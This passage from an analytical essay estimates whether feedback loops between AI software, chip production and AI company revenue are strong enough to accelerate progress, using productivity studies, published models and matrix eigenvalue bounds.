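Success rates are even less informative about AI's share of all research. Researchers choose which tasks to give AI, and presumably avoid those they expect it to fail. If they gave it 30% of their tasks and it completed half of those, it would have done 15% of the total. Better AI could even lower the success rate, if researchers responded by giving it harder tasks.

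### What AI does for productivity

Productivity studies come closer to measuring the effect of AI on research effort, but the only randomised evidence here is old. In METR's experiment of early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

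AI coding agents have improved a great deal since then, and their users report much larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers estimated that their productivity had risen by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about four with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this probably overstates the increase in useful work, because AI tends to write longer code than people do.

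The 2025 experiment is still useful as a warning about self-reports. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI, but the true figure was 0.84. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, a reported fourfold gain would be a true gain of about 2.7 times. There is no strong reason to expect the same error, but the example illustrates how much it could matter.

To avoid self-reports, Epoch AI had language models estimate how long an engineer without AI would have needed for the changes that people made to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The results up to mid-June 2026 suggest that AI increasingly helps engineers do more in a day. Epoch AI doesn't regard this as causal evidence, because nobody did the same work without AI for comparison.

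These studies compare work with and without AI, so they measure the total benefit of AI so far. The matrix requires an estimate of the benefit from the next improvement, which could be large even if the total is small, or the reverse.

### The core software loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate this benefit with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. They multiply three quantities:

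- the returns to research
- the percentage by which research effort rises when the index rises by one point
- the number of points by which the index rises when algorithms improve

They set the returns to research at 1, because both algorithms and research effort have roughly tripled each year. To estimate the effect of better algorithms, they assume it is the same as the effect of more computing power, and compare the scores of models trained with different amounts of it. Models score about 4.5 points higher for each doubling of computing power, or 0.065 points for each 1% increase.

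A 1% improvement in algorithms therefore adds 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point (1% ÷ 0.065). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies showed no clear gain from AI. If productivity has since risen fourfold, each point has raised it by about 9%, or 8.7% in continuous terms (ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087). The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, so a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of 0.56%. For the loop to reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over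 the same 16 points.

The total depends heavily on each of the inputs:

| Change to the calibration | Strength of the core loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Productivity rose 2.7 times instead of four times | 0.40 |
| Productivity rose twofold, the top of METR's survey range | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Returns to research are 1.9 instead of 1 | 1.07 |
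| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and they note that gains in human tasks add less to research when labour is only one of its inputs. Both points would lower the estimate of the loop's strength. The fourfold figure also comes from staff who used Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models have different scores, the gain per point changes.

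On the other hand, 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably increased. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the gain would have been about 6% per point at first and 19% at the end. The average would still be 9%, but the loop's strength would now be 1.13. A calibration based only on the start and end of the period can't distinguish this case from steady gains.

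The assumption about algorithms could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only when a company also has more computing power. Software research would then make little progress without the hardware and economic loops.

A second way to estimate the effect on research effort gives a stricter test. Cunningham and colleagues treat one more point on the index as equivalent to running 15% to 30% more AI researchers, a range taken from studies of how far extra computing power when a model is run can replace extra training. Multiplying this range by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives the effect of one point on research effort. The loop's strength is then between 0.98 and 1.95 times that share. The low end is nearly the same as the assumption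 in Davidson and colleagues' model that 1% better software provides 1% more AI labour.

With this method, the core loop can reach the threshold only if running AI takes up at least about half of research spending. A loop strength of 0.56 would require a share between 29% and 58%. No company has published its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with those of staff and experiments. If it were 10%, the loop's strength would be only 0.10 to 0.20. So either the fourfold productivity gain is much too high, or the estimate of 15% to 30% no longer holds for current models.

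The share is rising quickly, at least at OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The fraction must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. But OpenAI didn't report the final fraction, which could be anywhere from less than 1% to most of its research computing power.

The available evidence puts the core loop currently below the threshold, though with a wide margin of error. To reach the joint threshold, the other loops would need to contribute 0.9 if the core loop's strength is 0.1, but only 0.44 if it is 0.56.

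### AI in chip design and chip output

The best-known use of AI in hardware research is AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that learns to arrange blocks of circuits on a chip. *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2024) reports that Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in successive generations of its AI chips, and that AlphaChip does in hours what takes people weeks or months. A later system, AlphaEvolve, uses language models to write and improve algorithms. It found a way to simplify a circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google included the change in a planned chip (Novikov and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

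These examples show that the link exists, as Chan and colleagues note, but not how strong it is. Laying out a chip is one step in its design, and design is one part of hardware research. Companies that develop manufacturing processes and machines for printing circuits do much of the rest, often through slow physical experiments. Saving weeks on one step also doesn't shorten a project if engineers are waiting for something else.

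The result depends heavily on the missing share, the percentage of hardware research that AI does. With an r of 5, each percentage point adds 0.05 to the sum of the loops. A share of 2% would add 0.10, and a share of 10% would add 0.50, nearly as much as the whole core software loop in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. The published record on AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve doesn't rule out either share.

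The data on how many chips the industry makes are much better. According to Epoch AI figures used by Cunningham and colleagues, the total computing power of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, doubling about every seven months.

However, growth in output combines better chips with higher spending, so it doesn't measure feedback. If performance per dollar improves by 35% a year, computing power can grow 3.3 times a year only if spending grows about 2.4 times a year, so roughly three quarters of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from spending. Filling in the matrix requires knowing how much of the improvement in performance per dollar AI caused, and how much of the spending was funded by income that AI generated.

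### Revenue and investors' expectations

The strength of the economic loop depends on whether "output" means GDP or the revenue of AI companies. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three.

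If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 12 points a year, an increase in output of 0.8% over three years amounts to about 0.02% per point. A 1% increase in training compute adds 0.065 points, so if the executives are right, the loop from training compute through GDP and back has a negligible strength of about 0.001.

Using revenue gives a very different estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI data in which AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. At the same 12 points a year, revenue rises by a little over 9% per point, which gives the loop through training compute a strength of about 0.6. Together with the core software loop, at 0.56, this would already exceed the threshold.

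But this calculation attributes all revenue growth to better AI, when some of it comes from customers newly adopting existing models, from additional chips to serve them, and from sales taken from rivals. Growth also differs between companies, and Cunningham and colleagues name Anthropic as a notable exception to the tripling. By the same method, a company whose revenue rose twelvefold in a year would have a loop strength of about 1.35 from revenue and training compute alone, even if much of the increase came from customers it took from rivals.

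The calculation also assumes that spending rises one-for-one with revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies finance much of their spending with investors' money, which investors provide because they expect future profits. If revenue pays for 40% of a company's computing power and investors' contributions stay fixed, a 1% rise in revenue raises spending by 0.4%, and the loop's strength falls from 0.6 to 0.24.

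Investors' money belongs in the matrix only to the extent that it responds to AI progress. If each point on the index led investors to provide 5% more, their 60% of the spending would add about 0.2 to the loop, bringing it to 0.43. If they would have provided the same amount anyway, their money would be an outside input and wouldn't raise the eigenvalue. We can't tell which is true from past growth in spending, because it would look the same either way.

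Revenue understates the value of AI to its users. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026), who asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The total was substantially more than the companies' revenue. This extra value matters for estimates of the benefit to society, but companies can buy more chips only with the part of the value that they can collect or borrow against.

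### Entries without a usable estimate

Several entries have no estimate that an analyst could defend even as an order of magnitude:

| Missing quantity | What is available | What would help to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of hardware research | Individual cases such as AlphaChip | Research spending of chip designers and equipment makers, divided into staff, experiments and AI |
| AI's share of chip production | No figure comparable to those for software | The same division of costs for factories and their suppliers |
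| Share of software research spending that goes on running AI | OpenAI's 100-fold rise, without a starting level | Laboratories' internal accounts |
| Gain in research effort from a slightly better model | Self-reported total gains | An experiment that gives researchers different generations of a model at random |
| Gain in capability from more data | Very few figures on spending | Laboratories' purchases of data, together with benchmark results |
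| Extra investment due to better AI | Total revenue and total funding | Changes in the cost of raising money as models improve |
| Direct spillovers between software and chips | Historical trends that rise together | Periods or experiments in which only one of them changes |
| Links between laboratories | Examples of shared ideas | Records of which outside results each laboratory adopts, and what it gains |

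The share of spending that goes to running AI would be the easiest to obtain, because each laboratory can calculate it from its own accounts. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish it. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. The effect of a slightly better model would be harder to measure, but a company could do so by delaying a new model for some randomly chosen research teams and comparing their progress with that of the others.

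## When the strengths change as the loops run

Each entry in the matrix measures the effect of a 1% improvement under present conditions. If the loops are above the threshold, technology could improve a hundredfold, and by then conditions will have changed. AI labour may have outgrown the human work and computing power it depends on, or a field may be running out of ideas. A matrix measured today shows whether progress is speeding up now, but an analyst must estimate how the entries will change to find out how long the acceleration can last.

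### Why abundant AI labour loses its effect

How soon a shortage starts to matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If AI labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labour, a company that keeps its costs down will use σ% more AI labour per human researcher. Suppose the relative price of AI labour halves. With a σ of 2, the company uses four times as much AI per researcher, so AI takes a larger share of its budget. With a σ of 1, it uses twice as much and the share stays the same. With a σ of 0.5, it uses only about 1.4 times as much and the share falls. Inputs with a σ above 1 are called substitutes, and those with a σ below 1 complements. (This σ has nothing to do with Burtsev's, which stands for the hardness of the research frontier.)

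The Cobb-Douglas formula, which gave the threshold of 13% automation, has a σ of 1, so f, the percentage by which 1% more AI labour raises research effort, stayed constant however much AI labour there was. With complements, where σ is below 1, f falls as AI labour grows. Suppose a research project takes one day of AI work followed by one day of human work (a σ of 0.5). At first f is 0.5, because the AI work takes half the time. Ten times as much AI labour cuts the project from 2 days to 1.1, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. The AI work then takes only 0.1 of the 1.1 days, so f falls to 0.09. A hundred times as much AI labour as at the start makes research 1.98 times as fast, and no amount can more than double the speed.

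If r is 2.4, this loop starts with a strength of 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2, but it drops below the threshold once AI labour has grown by 40%.

AI labour can keep its effect if AI also takes over more of the human tasks. The last column of this table uses a formula from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, in which researchers move to the tasks that AI can't yet do:

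| AI labour relative to human labour | f if AI keeps doing half of the tasks | Share of tasks AI must do to keep f at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 times | 0.09 | 76% |
| 100 times | 0.01 | 91% |
| 1,000 times | 0.001 | 97% |

Benjamin Jones (2025) finds in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the same three quantities determine how much AI can speed up any research field: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

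### How fast AI has to take over human tasks

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Tadepalli calculates how fast that must be for software research, holding the number of chips and human researchers fixed.

However much AI labour there is, research can't go faster than people can do their remaining tasks. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the share of tasks left to people halves. They then have half as many tasks and twice as many researchers for each, so their part of a project takes a quarter of the time. In general, each 1% cut in the human share raises the speed limit on research by 1/(1 − σ)%. If a 1% improvement in software cuts the human share by μ%, progress keeps accelerating only if

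λμ/(1 − σ) > β

AI labour must also grow fast enough, because the same chips are spread more thinly as AI takes on more tasks. If 1% better software provides η% more AI labour, λη must also exceed β. Dividing the left side of each condition by β gives a return to automation and a return to AI labour. As software improves, the software entry in the matrix tends towards the smaller of these returns.

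With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and η = 1, the return to AI labour is 1.2, which is above the required 1. The return to automation exceeds 1 only if μ is above 0.42, so each doubling of software efficiency must remove at least a quarter of the remaining human tasks. If it removes only a fifth, the entry eventually falls to 0.77 and progress slows.

If AI can never do some of the tasks, the human share stops shrinking and the entry falls to zero. With σ at 0.5 and 5% of tasks permanently left to people, research can go at most 400 times as fast as it would without AI. At that limit, software progress slows, as it would in any field with fixed research effort. But a 400-fold increase in research effort could transform the technology before progress slows.

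Tadepalli estimates the return to AI labour by dividing growth in the efficiency of running AI by growth in research staff, which gives 1.07. The estimate of the return to automation uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work, and attributes 46% of the growth to better software, which gives a return of 3.45. When Tadepalli varies all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, and the return to AI labour is the smaller one in 80%. The 49% depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, so it is not a probability of acceleration.

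The figure of 3.45 may be much too high. Anthropic estimates that Claude's share of its research and development rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year, which means the remaining share fell by about a quarter. Tadepalli's figures imply a fall of about 70% over the same period. At Anthropic's pace, the return to automation would be about 0.8, which is below the threshold. But 0.8 may be too low, because AI may lead less of the work than it could do.

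### Weak links in the whole economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the economy, with a σ of 0.3. It calls tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output. Half of all paid work accounts for a third of GDP. If AI became infinitely productive at that half and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives an example from research. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

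The historical evidence also suggests that extending automation to new tasks matters more than improving machines at old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950. They call their measurement of past automation "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each period.

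Their model of the future covers both production and research. When the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, the strength of the combined loop is approximately

(0.5% + 1.43·x) / 3%

where x is the percentage by which the human share shrinks each year, 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, and 3% is initial economic growth. The loop reaches the threshold when x is about 1.75%. Jones and Tonetti use 1.7% to continue the history of US business, which leaves the loop just below the threshold, and 4% to make the whole economy resemble the computer industry, which gives a strength of about 2.

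At the slower pace, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether AI eventually does every task or 3% of tasks always need people, although it later explodes in the first case and falls to a low rate in the second. At the faster pace, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Anthropic's research has become automated far faster than 4% a year, but it is only one part of the economy.

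### Labour and computing power in AI research

Even if AI did all the thinking, it would still need computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study whether more AI labour could make up for a shortage of it. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the number of chips stays fixed. The condition for explosive progress in software then depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power:

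| σ | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's share of research effort is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find |

If labour makes up a third of research effort, an r of 1.2 is enough for an explosion when σ is above 1, but r must exceed 3 when σ is exactly 1. When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort however much AI labour there is. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

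To estimate σ, they use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power and employees are substitutes. The estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

But leading models also grew, so a useful experiment may now need much more computing power. A second version of the model combines labour with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the scale of its leading models. This number depends on computing power for research divided by computing power for training. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

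These results put software on opposite sides of the threshold if r is a little above 1. Whitfill and Wu point out that allowing for training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate if the first version were right. However, the second version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of possible experiments constant. The second version's estimate therefore depends only on how staff numbers moved with wages and prices, so it isn't much evidence that experiments and labour are complements.

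Even the ratio of one third is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025) that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect either estimate, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both.

### Limits to parallel research

Some research also takes time that extra researchers can't save. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. The factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Standard growth models allow for some duplication of effort, but in them every doubling of researchers still speeds up progress by the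 same percentage.

In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current technology allows to run in parallel. Accurate simulators and better ways of coordinating AI agents raise the limit on parallel work. A shortage of researchers has probably been the bigger constraint so far, so historical estimates of r are little help in predicting how fast this limit can rise.

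Suppose AI does all software research, r is 1.2, and 1% better software provides 1% more AI labour. If that 1% improvement also raises the limit on parallel work by at least 1%, the loop keeps its strength of 1.2. If it raises the limit by only 0.9%, the strength falls to 1.08 once the limit applies, so progress still accelerates but more slowly. At 0.83% the strength is 1, which gives steady exponential growth, and below that, progress slows.

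Trammell expects automation to raise the limit once, by a large amount, because copies of an AI start with the same knowledge and can share their work without years of training. The limit applies to the number of researchers, so progress could still speed up if each AI became more intelligent. To measure the limit, Trammell suggests giving progressively larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and recording the team size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

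### When opportunities run out

Burtsev models a research paradigm with a finite frontier. Capability starts at 0 and can't exceed 1 without a new paradigm. As AI advances, a larger fraction of its potential help survives testing and deployment, which strengthens the loop. But further progress also gets harder, without limit, as capability approaches 1. The reproduction number therefore rises and then falls. These are the values for an illustrative scenario in which it only just passes the threshold:

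| Capability | Fraction of AI's help that survives | Hardness of further progress | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.30 |

An analyst could measure 0.75 at the start, when the loop is about to pass the threshold, or at a capability of 0.5, when it has already fallen back below it. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to measure how the survival of AI's help and the difficulty of progress are changing.

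The short period above the threshold has lasting effects, helping to bring the first capability milestone (0.5) forward from year 24 to year 13 and the second (0.8) from year 96 to year 25. With feedback five times as strong, AI reaches both milestones within five years, less than six months apart, and the reproduction number falls below 1 only after the second milestone.

A new paradigm can restart the acceleration by moving the frontier. If a breakthrough at a capability of 0.5 doubled the remaining room for improvement, the hardness would halve and the reproduction number would rise from 0.75 to about 1.5. Progress could therefore come in several bursts. Nobody knows how much room the current paradigm has left.

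Cunningham and colleagues show that progress can also come in "growth spurts" when AI helps with only part of the research. Suppose training a model requires two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them. If that algorithm initially uses 90 of the 100 units of compute required, making it ten times as efficient reduces the total to 19. Even if it needed no compute at all, the other algorithm would still use 10 units, so overall efficiency can rise at most tenfold.

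The acceleration ends long before that. Suppose that 1% higher overall efficiency speeds up research on the improvable algorithm by 0.75%, and that this research has a β of 0.5. At first, a 1% improvement in the algorithm raises overall efficiency by 0.9% and speeds up the research by about 0.68%, which is more than the 0.5% lost to diminishing returns. The research keeps accelerating until the algorithm is 4.5 times as efficient and its share of the cost has fallen to two thirds. But overall efficiency stops accelerating when the algorithm is 1.5 times as efficient, because each further improvement adds less to the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a term to their condition for how this contribution changes, which a matrix of current strengths doesn't include.

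A spurt also ends when an algorithm nears a natural limit. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs. Slower research on designs could then hold back the rest.

### Whether one loop can relieve another's bottleneck

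When labour and experiments are complements, abundant AI labour weakens the software loop but strengthens the link from chips to software. An extra 1% of AI labour then hardly speeds up research, while an extra 1% of computing power for experiments speeds it up by almost 1%. Whether the joint system stays above the threshold depends on how much of that computing power the other loops can supply.

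Suppose software has an r of 1 and labour makes up a third of its research effort. Better software adds only to AI labour, but more chips add to both AI labour and experiments. Suppose also that 1% more AI labour eventually leads to 0.6% more computing power, through chip research and revenue:

| | From 1% better software | From 1% more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in software, at first | 0.33% | 1% |
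| Improvement in software, once AI labour is abundant | close to 0 | 1% |
| Increase in computing power | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The dominant eigenvalue falls from 1.25 to 1.13, so the pair stays above the threshold even though the software loop has almost no strength of its own. Better software still leads to more chips, which make more experiments possible. Cunningham and colleagues note that economic feedback could relieve bottlenecks in this way.

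In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, this relief would disappear if a laboratory used its extra chips to enlarge experiments and training runs in the same proportion. The laboratory could then run no more experiments near the scale of its leading models than before. The link from computing power to software would also fall towards zero, leaving an eigenvalue of 0.6. The laboratory could avoid this if it let training runs grow more slowly than research computing power, or if AI got better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

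The kind of chip progress matters too. Trammell points out that more chips allow more experiments at once, but many experiments consist of steps that have to wait for earlier ones, and only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten these experiments. Building more factories therefore wouldn't relieve this bottleneck.

Some shortages weaken several loops at once. If AI labour outgrows human labour in every activity, f falls in all of them. With 15% automation everywhere, the model by Davidson and colleagues gives a total strength of 1.13. If f fell by a fifth in software research alone, the total would drop only to 1.10. If f fell by a fifth in every activity, the total would drop to 0.90, because multiplying every entry in the matrix by 0.8 also multiplies the eigenvalue by 0.8.

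A shortage of electricity or data centres could affect training, experiments and the running of AI systems that do research, all at once. Burtsev simulates such a shortage as a cap on the AI that companies can deploy, which delays progress without changing the reproduction number. But Burtsev also notes that computing power can affect the feedback, for example by shortening development cycles. In that case, the matrix should include the shortage too.

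To correct for changing strengths, an analyst can recalculate the matrix at several points along the expected path. In the example with software and computing power, suppose σ between AI labour and experiments is 0.5. Suppose also that a growing shortage of human chip engineers weakens the effect of AI labour on computing power:

| AI labour relative to experiments | Effect of software on itself | Effect of either on computing power | Dominant eigenvalue |
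|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 0.33 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| 10 times | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.02 |
| 100 times | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.87 |

The loops stay above the threshold for slightly more than the first tenfold increase. If AI took over enough of the chip engineers' work to keep the effect on computing power at 0.6, the eigenvalue would still be 1.13 after a hundredfold increase.

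## What a partly measured matrix can establish

Nobody has a complete matrix for AI. There are rough estimates of software's effect on itself, but none for most of the links between software, chips and revenue. An incomplete matrix can still put limits on the dominant eigenvalue. If the lower limit is above 1, or the upper limit is below 1, the missing entries can't change which side of the threshold the system is on.

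### Lower limits

This hypothetical matrix has three blanks:

| | From 1% better software | From 1% better chips | From 1% more revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5 | ? | 0.2 |
| Chips | 0.3 | 0.4 | ? |
| Revenue | 0.4 | ? | 0.1 |

If no entry is negative, filling in a blank cannot lower the eigenvalue. Setting every blank to zero therefore gives the best lower limit, 0.65.

Deleting entries can't raise the eigenvalue either, so there are quicker ways to find a lower limit for the whole system. If we keep only the self terms, each group multiplies on its own, so the eigenvalue is at least the largest self term, 0.5. If we keep only software and revenue, whose four entries are all known, their joint eigenvalue of 0.65 is a lower limit. If we keep only the links around one circuit, the eigenvalue is at least their geometric mean. For the circuit from software to revenue and back, that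 is √(0.4 × 0.2) = 0.28.

The circuit rule is weak here, but it is useful when the self terms are unknown. Suppose 1% better chips raise revenue by 1.5%, 1% more revenue improves software by 0.9%, and 1% better software improves chips by 0.8%. The product is 1.08, so the original 1% returns as 1.08% after three steps. The eigenvalue is at least the cube root of 1.08, about 1.03, so the system is above the threshold whatever the other entries are.

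A lower limit below 1 doesn't show that a system is below the threshold.

### Upper limits

Suppose software, chips and revenue all rise by 1%. Each row sum of the matrix is then the percentage gain in one of them in the next round. If no row sum exceeds 0.9, no gain exceeds 0.9% in the next round or 0.81% in the one after, so the eigenvalue can't exceed 0.9. By the same reasoning, it can't be lower than the smallest row sum.

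If none of the three blanks exceeds 0.2, the rows add up to at most 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, and the system is below the threshold. If each blank could be as large as 0.5, the sums could reach 1.2, 1.2 and 1.0 and the eigenvalue 1.15, so the system could be on either side of the threshold. The conclusion changes at a limit of about 0.35, so an analyst could rule out acceleration without measuring any of the blanks, by showing that no blank exceeds that limit.

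Ruling out a joint acceleration requires an upper limit on every link that is part of a circuit. Even if the other two blank entries are zero, the system passes the threshold once the effect of chips on software exceeds 0.82. Finding one link that could be large enough is much easier, so sceptics of acceleration need more data than people who merely consider it possible.

Column sums bound the eigenvalue in the same way. In the earlier example with two laboratories and a chip industry, the row sums range from 0.9 to 1.2 and the column sums from 1.0 to 1.3, so the eigenvalue is between 1.0 and 1.2. It is strictly above 1.0 because all three groups are linked and the column sums differ; its value is about 1.08. The column sums are therefore enough to show that the three groups together pass the threshold.

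*Assortativity and the Probability of Epidemic Extinction*, a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic, includes a matrix for two age groups in Mexico. Its self terms are 1.41 and 0.87, and its links are 0.34 and 0.35. The eigenvalue is between the larger self term, 1.41, and the larger row sum, 1.75, and the published value is 1.58. The 1.41 alone would have been enough to conclude that the disease would spread.

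### Why a link in one direction settles nothing

The size of a single link depends on the units. In *Empirical Estimation of R0 for Unknown Transmission Functions*, Potapov, Merrill and colleagues (2015) studied chronic wasting disease in Alberta deer. They knew what fraction of the tested males and females had the disease, but not how many deer of each sex there were. They proved that these fractions are enough to calculate R₀, provided infected deer don't move between groups.

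Suppose there are three females for every male. Measured in fractions of each sex, the link from females to males is 0.4 and the link from males to females is 0.3. Measured in numbers of deer, the first link falls to 0.4/3 = 0.13 and the second rises to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The product is 0.12 either way. The product around a circuit of any length also stays the same, because each group's unit enters once where the circuit arrives at the group and once where it leaves, and the two cancel. The eigenvalue depends only on self terms and products around circuits, so it doesn't change either.

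In the core software loop, for example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index affects each part of the loop but not the product of the parts. If the index had ten times as many points, the same improvement in algorithms would add ten times as many points, but each point would raise research effort by a tenth as much.

A finding that AI greatly speeds up chip design is therefore uninformative about the joint threshold until someone also measures how better chips affect AI. Tests of AI's research skills have the same limitation. Burtsev notes that benchmarks such as RE-Bench and PaperBench measure parts of the loop, but not how much a more capable AI speeds up the development of the next one.

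Changing the units changes the row sums but not the eigenvalue, so a good choice of units narrows the bracket. In the example with two laboratories, suppose chips improve by only 0.7% when each laboratory's software improves by 1%. Each laboratory then gains 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1.08%. Chips gain 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75%, which is 1.07 times the original 0.7%. The eigenvalue must therefore be between 1.07 and 1.08. An analyst can try any mix of improvements, and finding one mix in which every group gains more than its initial improvement proves that the system is above the threshold.

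### Two loops with an unknown link

For two groups with self terms a and d and links b and c, Potapov and colleagues use the relation

bc = (λ − a)(λ − d)

where λ is the dominant eigenvalue. Setting λ to 1 gives the condition for two coupled reactor regions, that the product of the links must exceed the product of the shortfalls.

Suppose analysts have measured self terms of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. For progress to accelerate, the product of the two links between them must exceed (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15. A product of 0.12 gives a largest eigenvalue of 0.96, so progress slows, while a product of 0.18 gives 1.04, so it accelerates. If one link is 0.4, the other must exceed 0.375, but if one is 0.1, the other must exceed 1.5.

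If the self terms are 0.9 and 0.7 instead of 0.7 and 0.5, the product of the links needed to reach the threshold falls to 0.03, a fifth of its previous value. Links of 0.17 each way would then be enough, compared with 0.39 before. An analyst who knows the self terms only to within 0.2 couldn't tell whether a product of 0.1 puts the system above the threshold of 1, because the eigenvalue would be 0.93 with the lower self terms and 1.13 with the higher ones.

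### The missing 0.44

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration is that the strengths of the core loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. If the core loop's strength is about 0.56, their formula implies that economic loops totaling 0.44 would bring the sum to the threshold, though they do not report this as a finding. They calibrated only the core loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower, and left the economic loops for future work.

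If better AI caused all the growth in AI companies' revenue, and spending kept pace with revenue, the loop through training compute would have a strength of about 0.6, as calculated earlier. If computing power makes up two thirds of research effort and r is 1, the loop through research compute would add two thirds of that, or about 0.4. The economic loops would then total about 1.

Better AI would have to cause about 44% of revenue growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, to close the gap. If the core loop's strength is only 0.28, the required share would be nearly three quarters. Nobody has measured the actual share, and neither figure is implausible on present evidence.

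If investors provided 60% of AI companies' spending regardless of progress, the economic loops would total at most 0.40, so the gap would barely stay open. If output means GDP instead of revenue, these loops would contribute almost nothing.

The 0.56 relies on self-reported productivity gains that are probably too high. Part of it may also belong to the economic loops, because staff became more productive while their companies were running far more AI, and revenue or investors paid for the extra computing power. Adding an economic loop through research compute to the full 0.56 would count that part twice.

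METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and says a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out. A shortage of data, computing power or experiments could stop such an acceleration, but METR doesn't find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming. So none of them yet gives the matrix a reliable upper limit.

### Why observed rates cannot fill in the matrix

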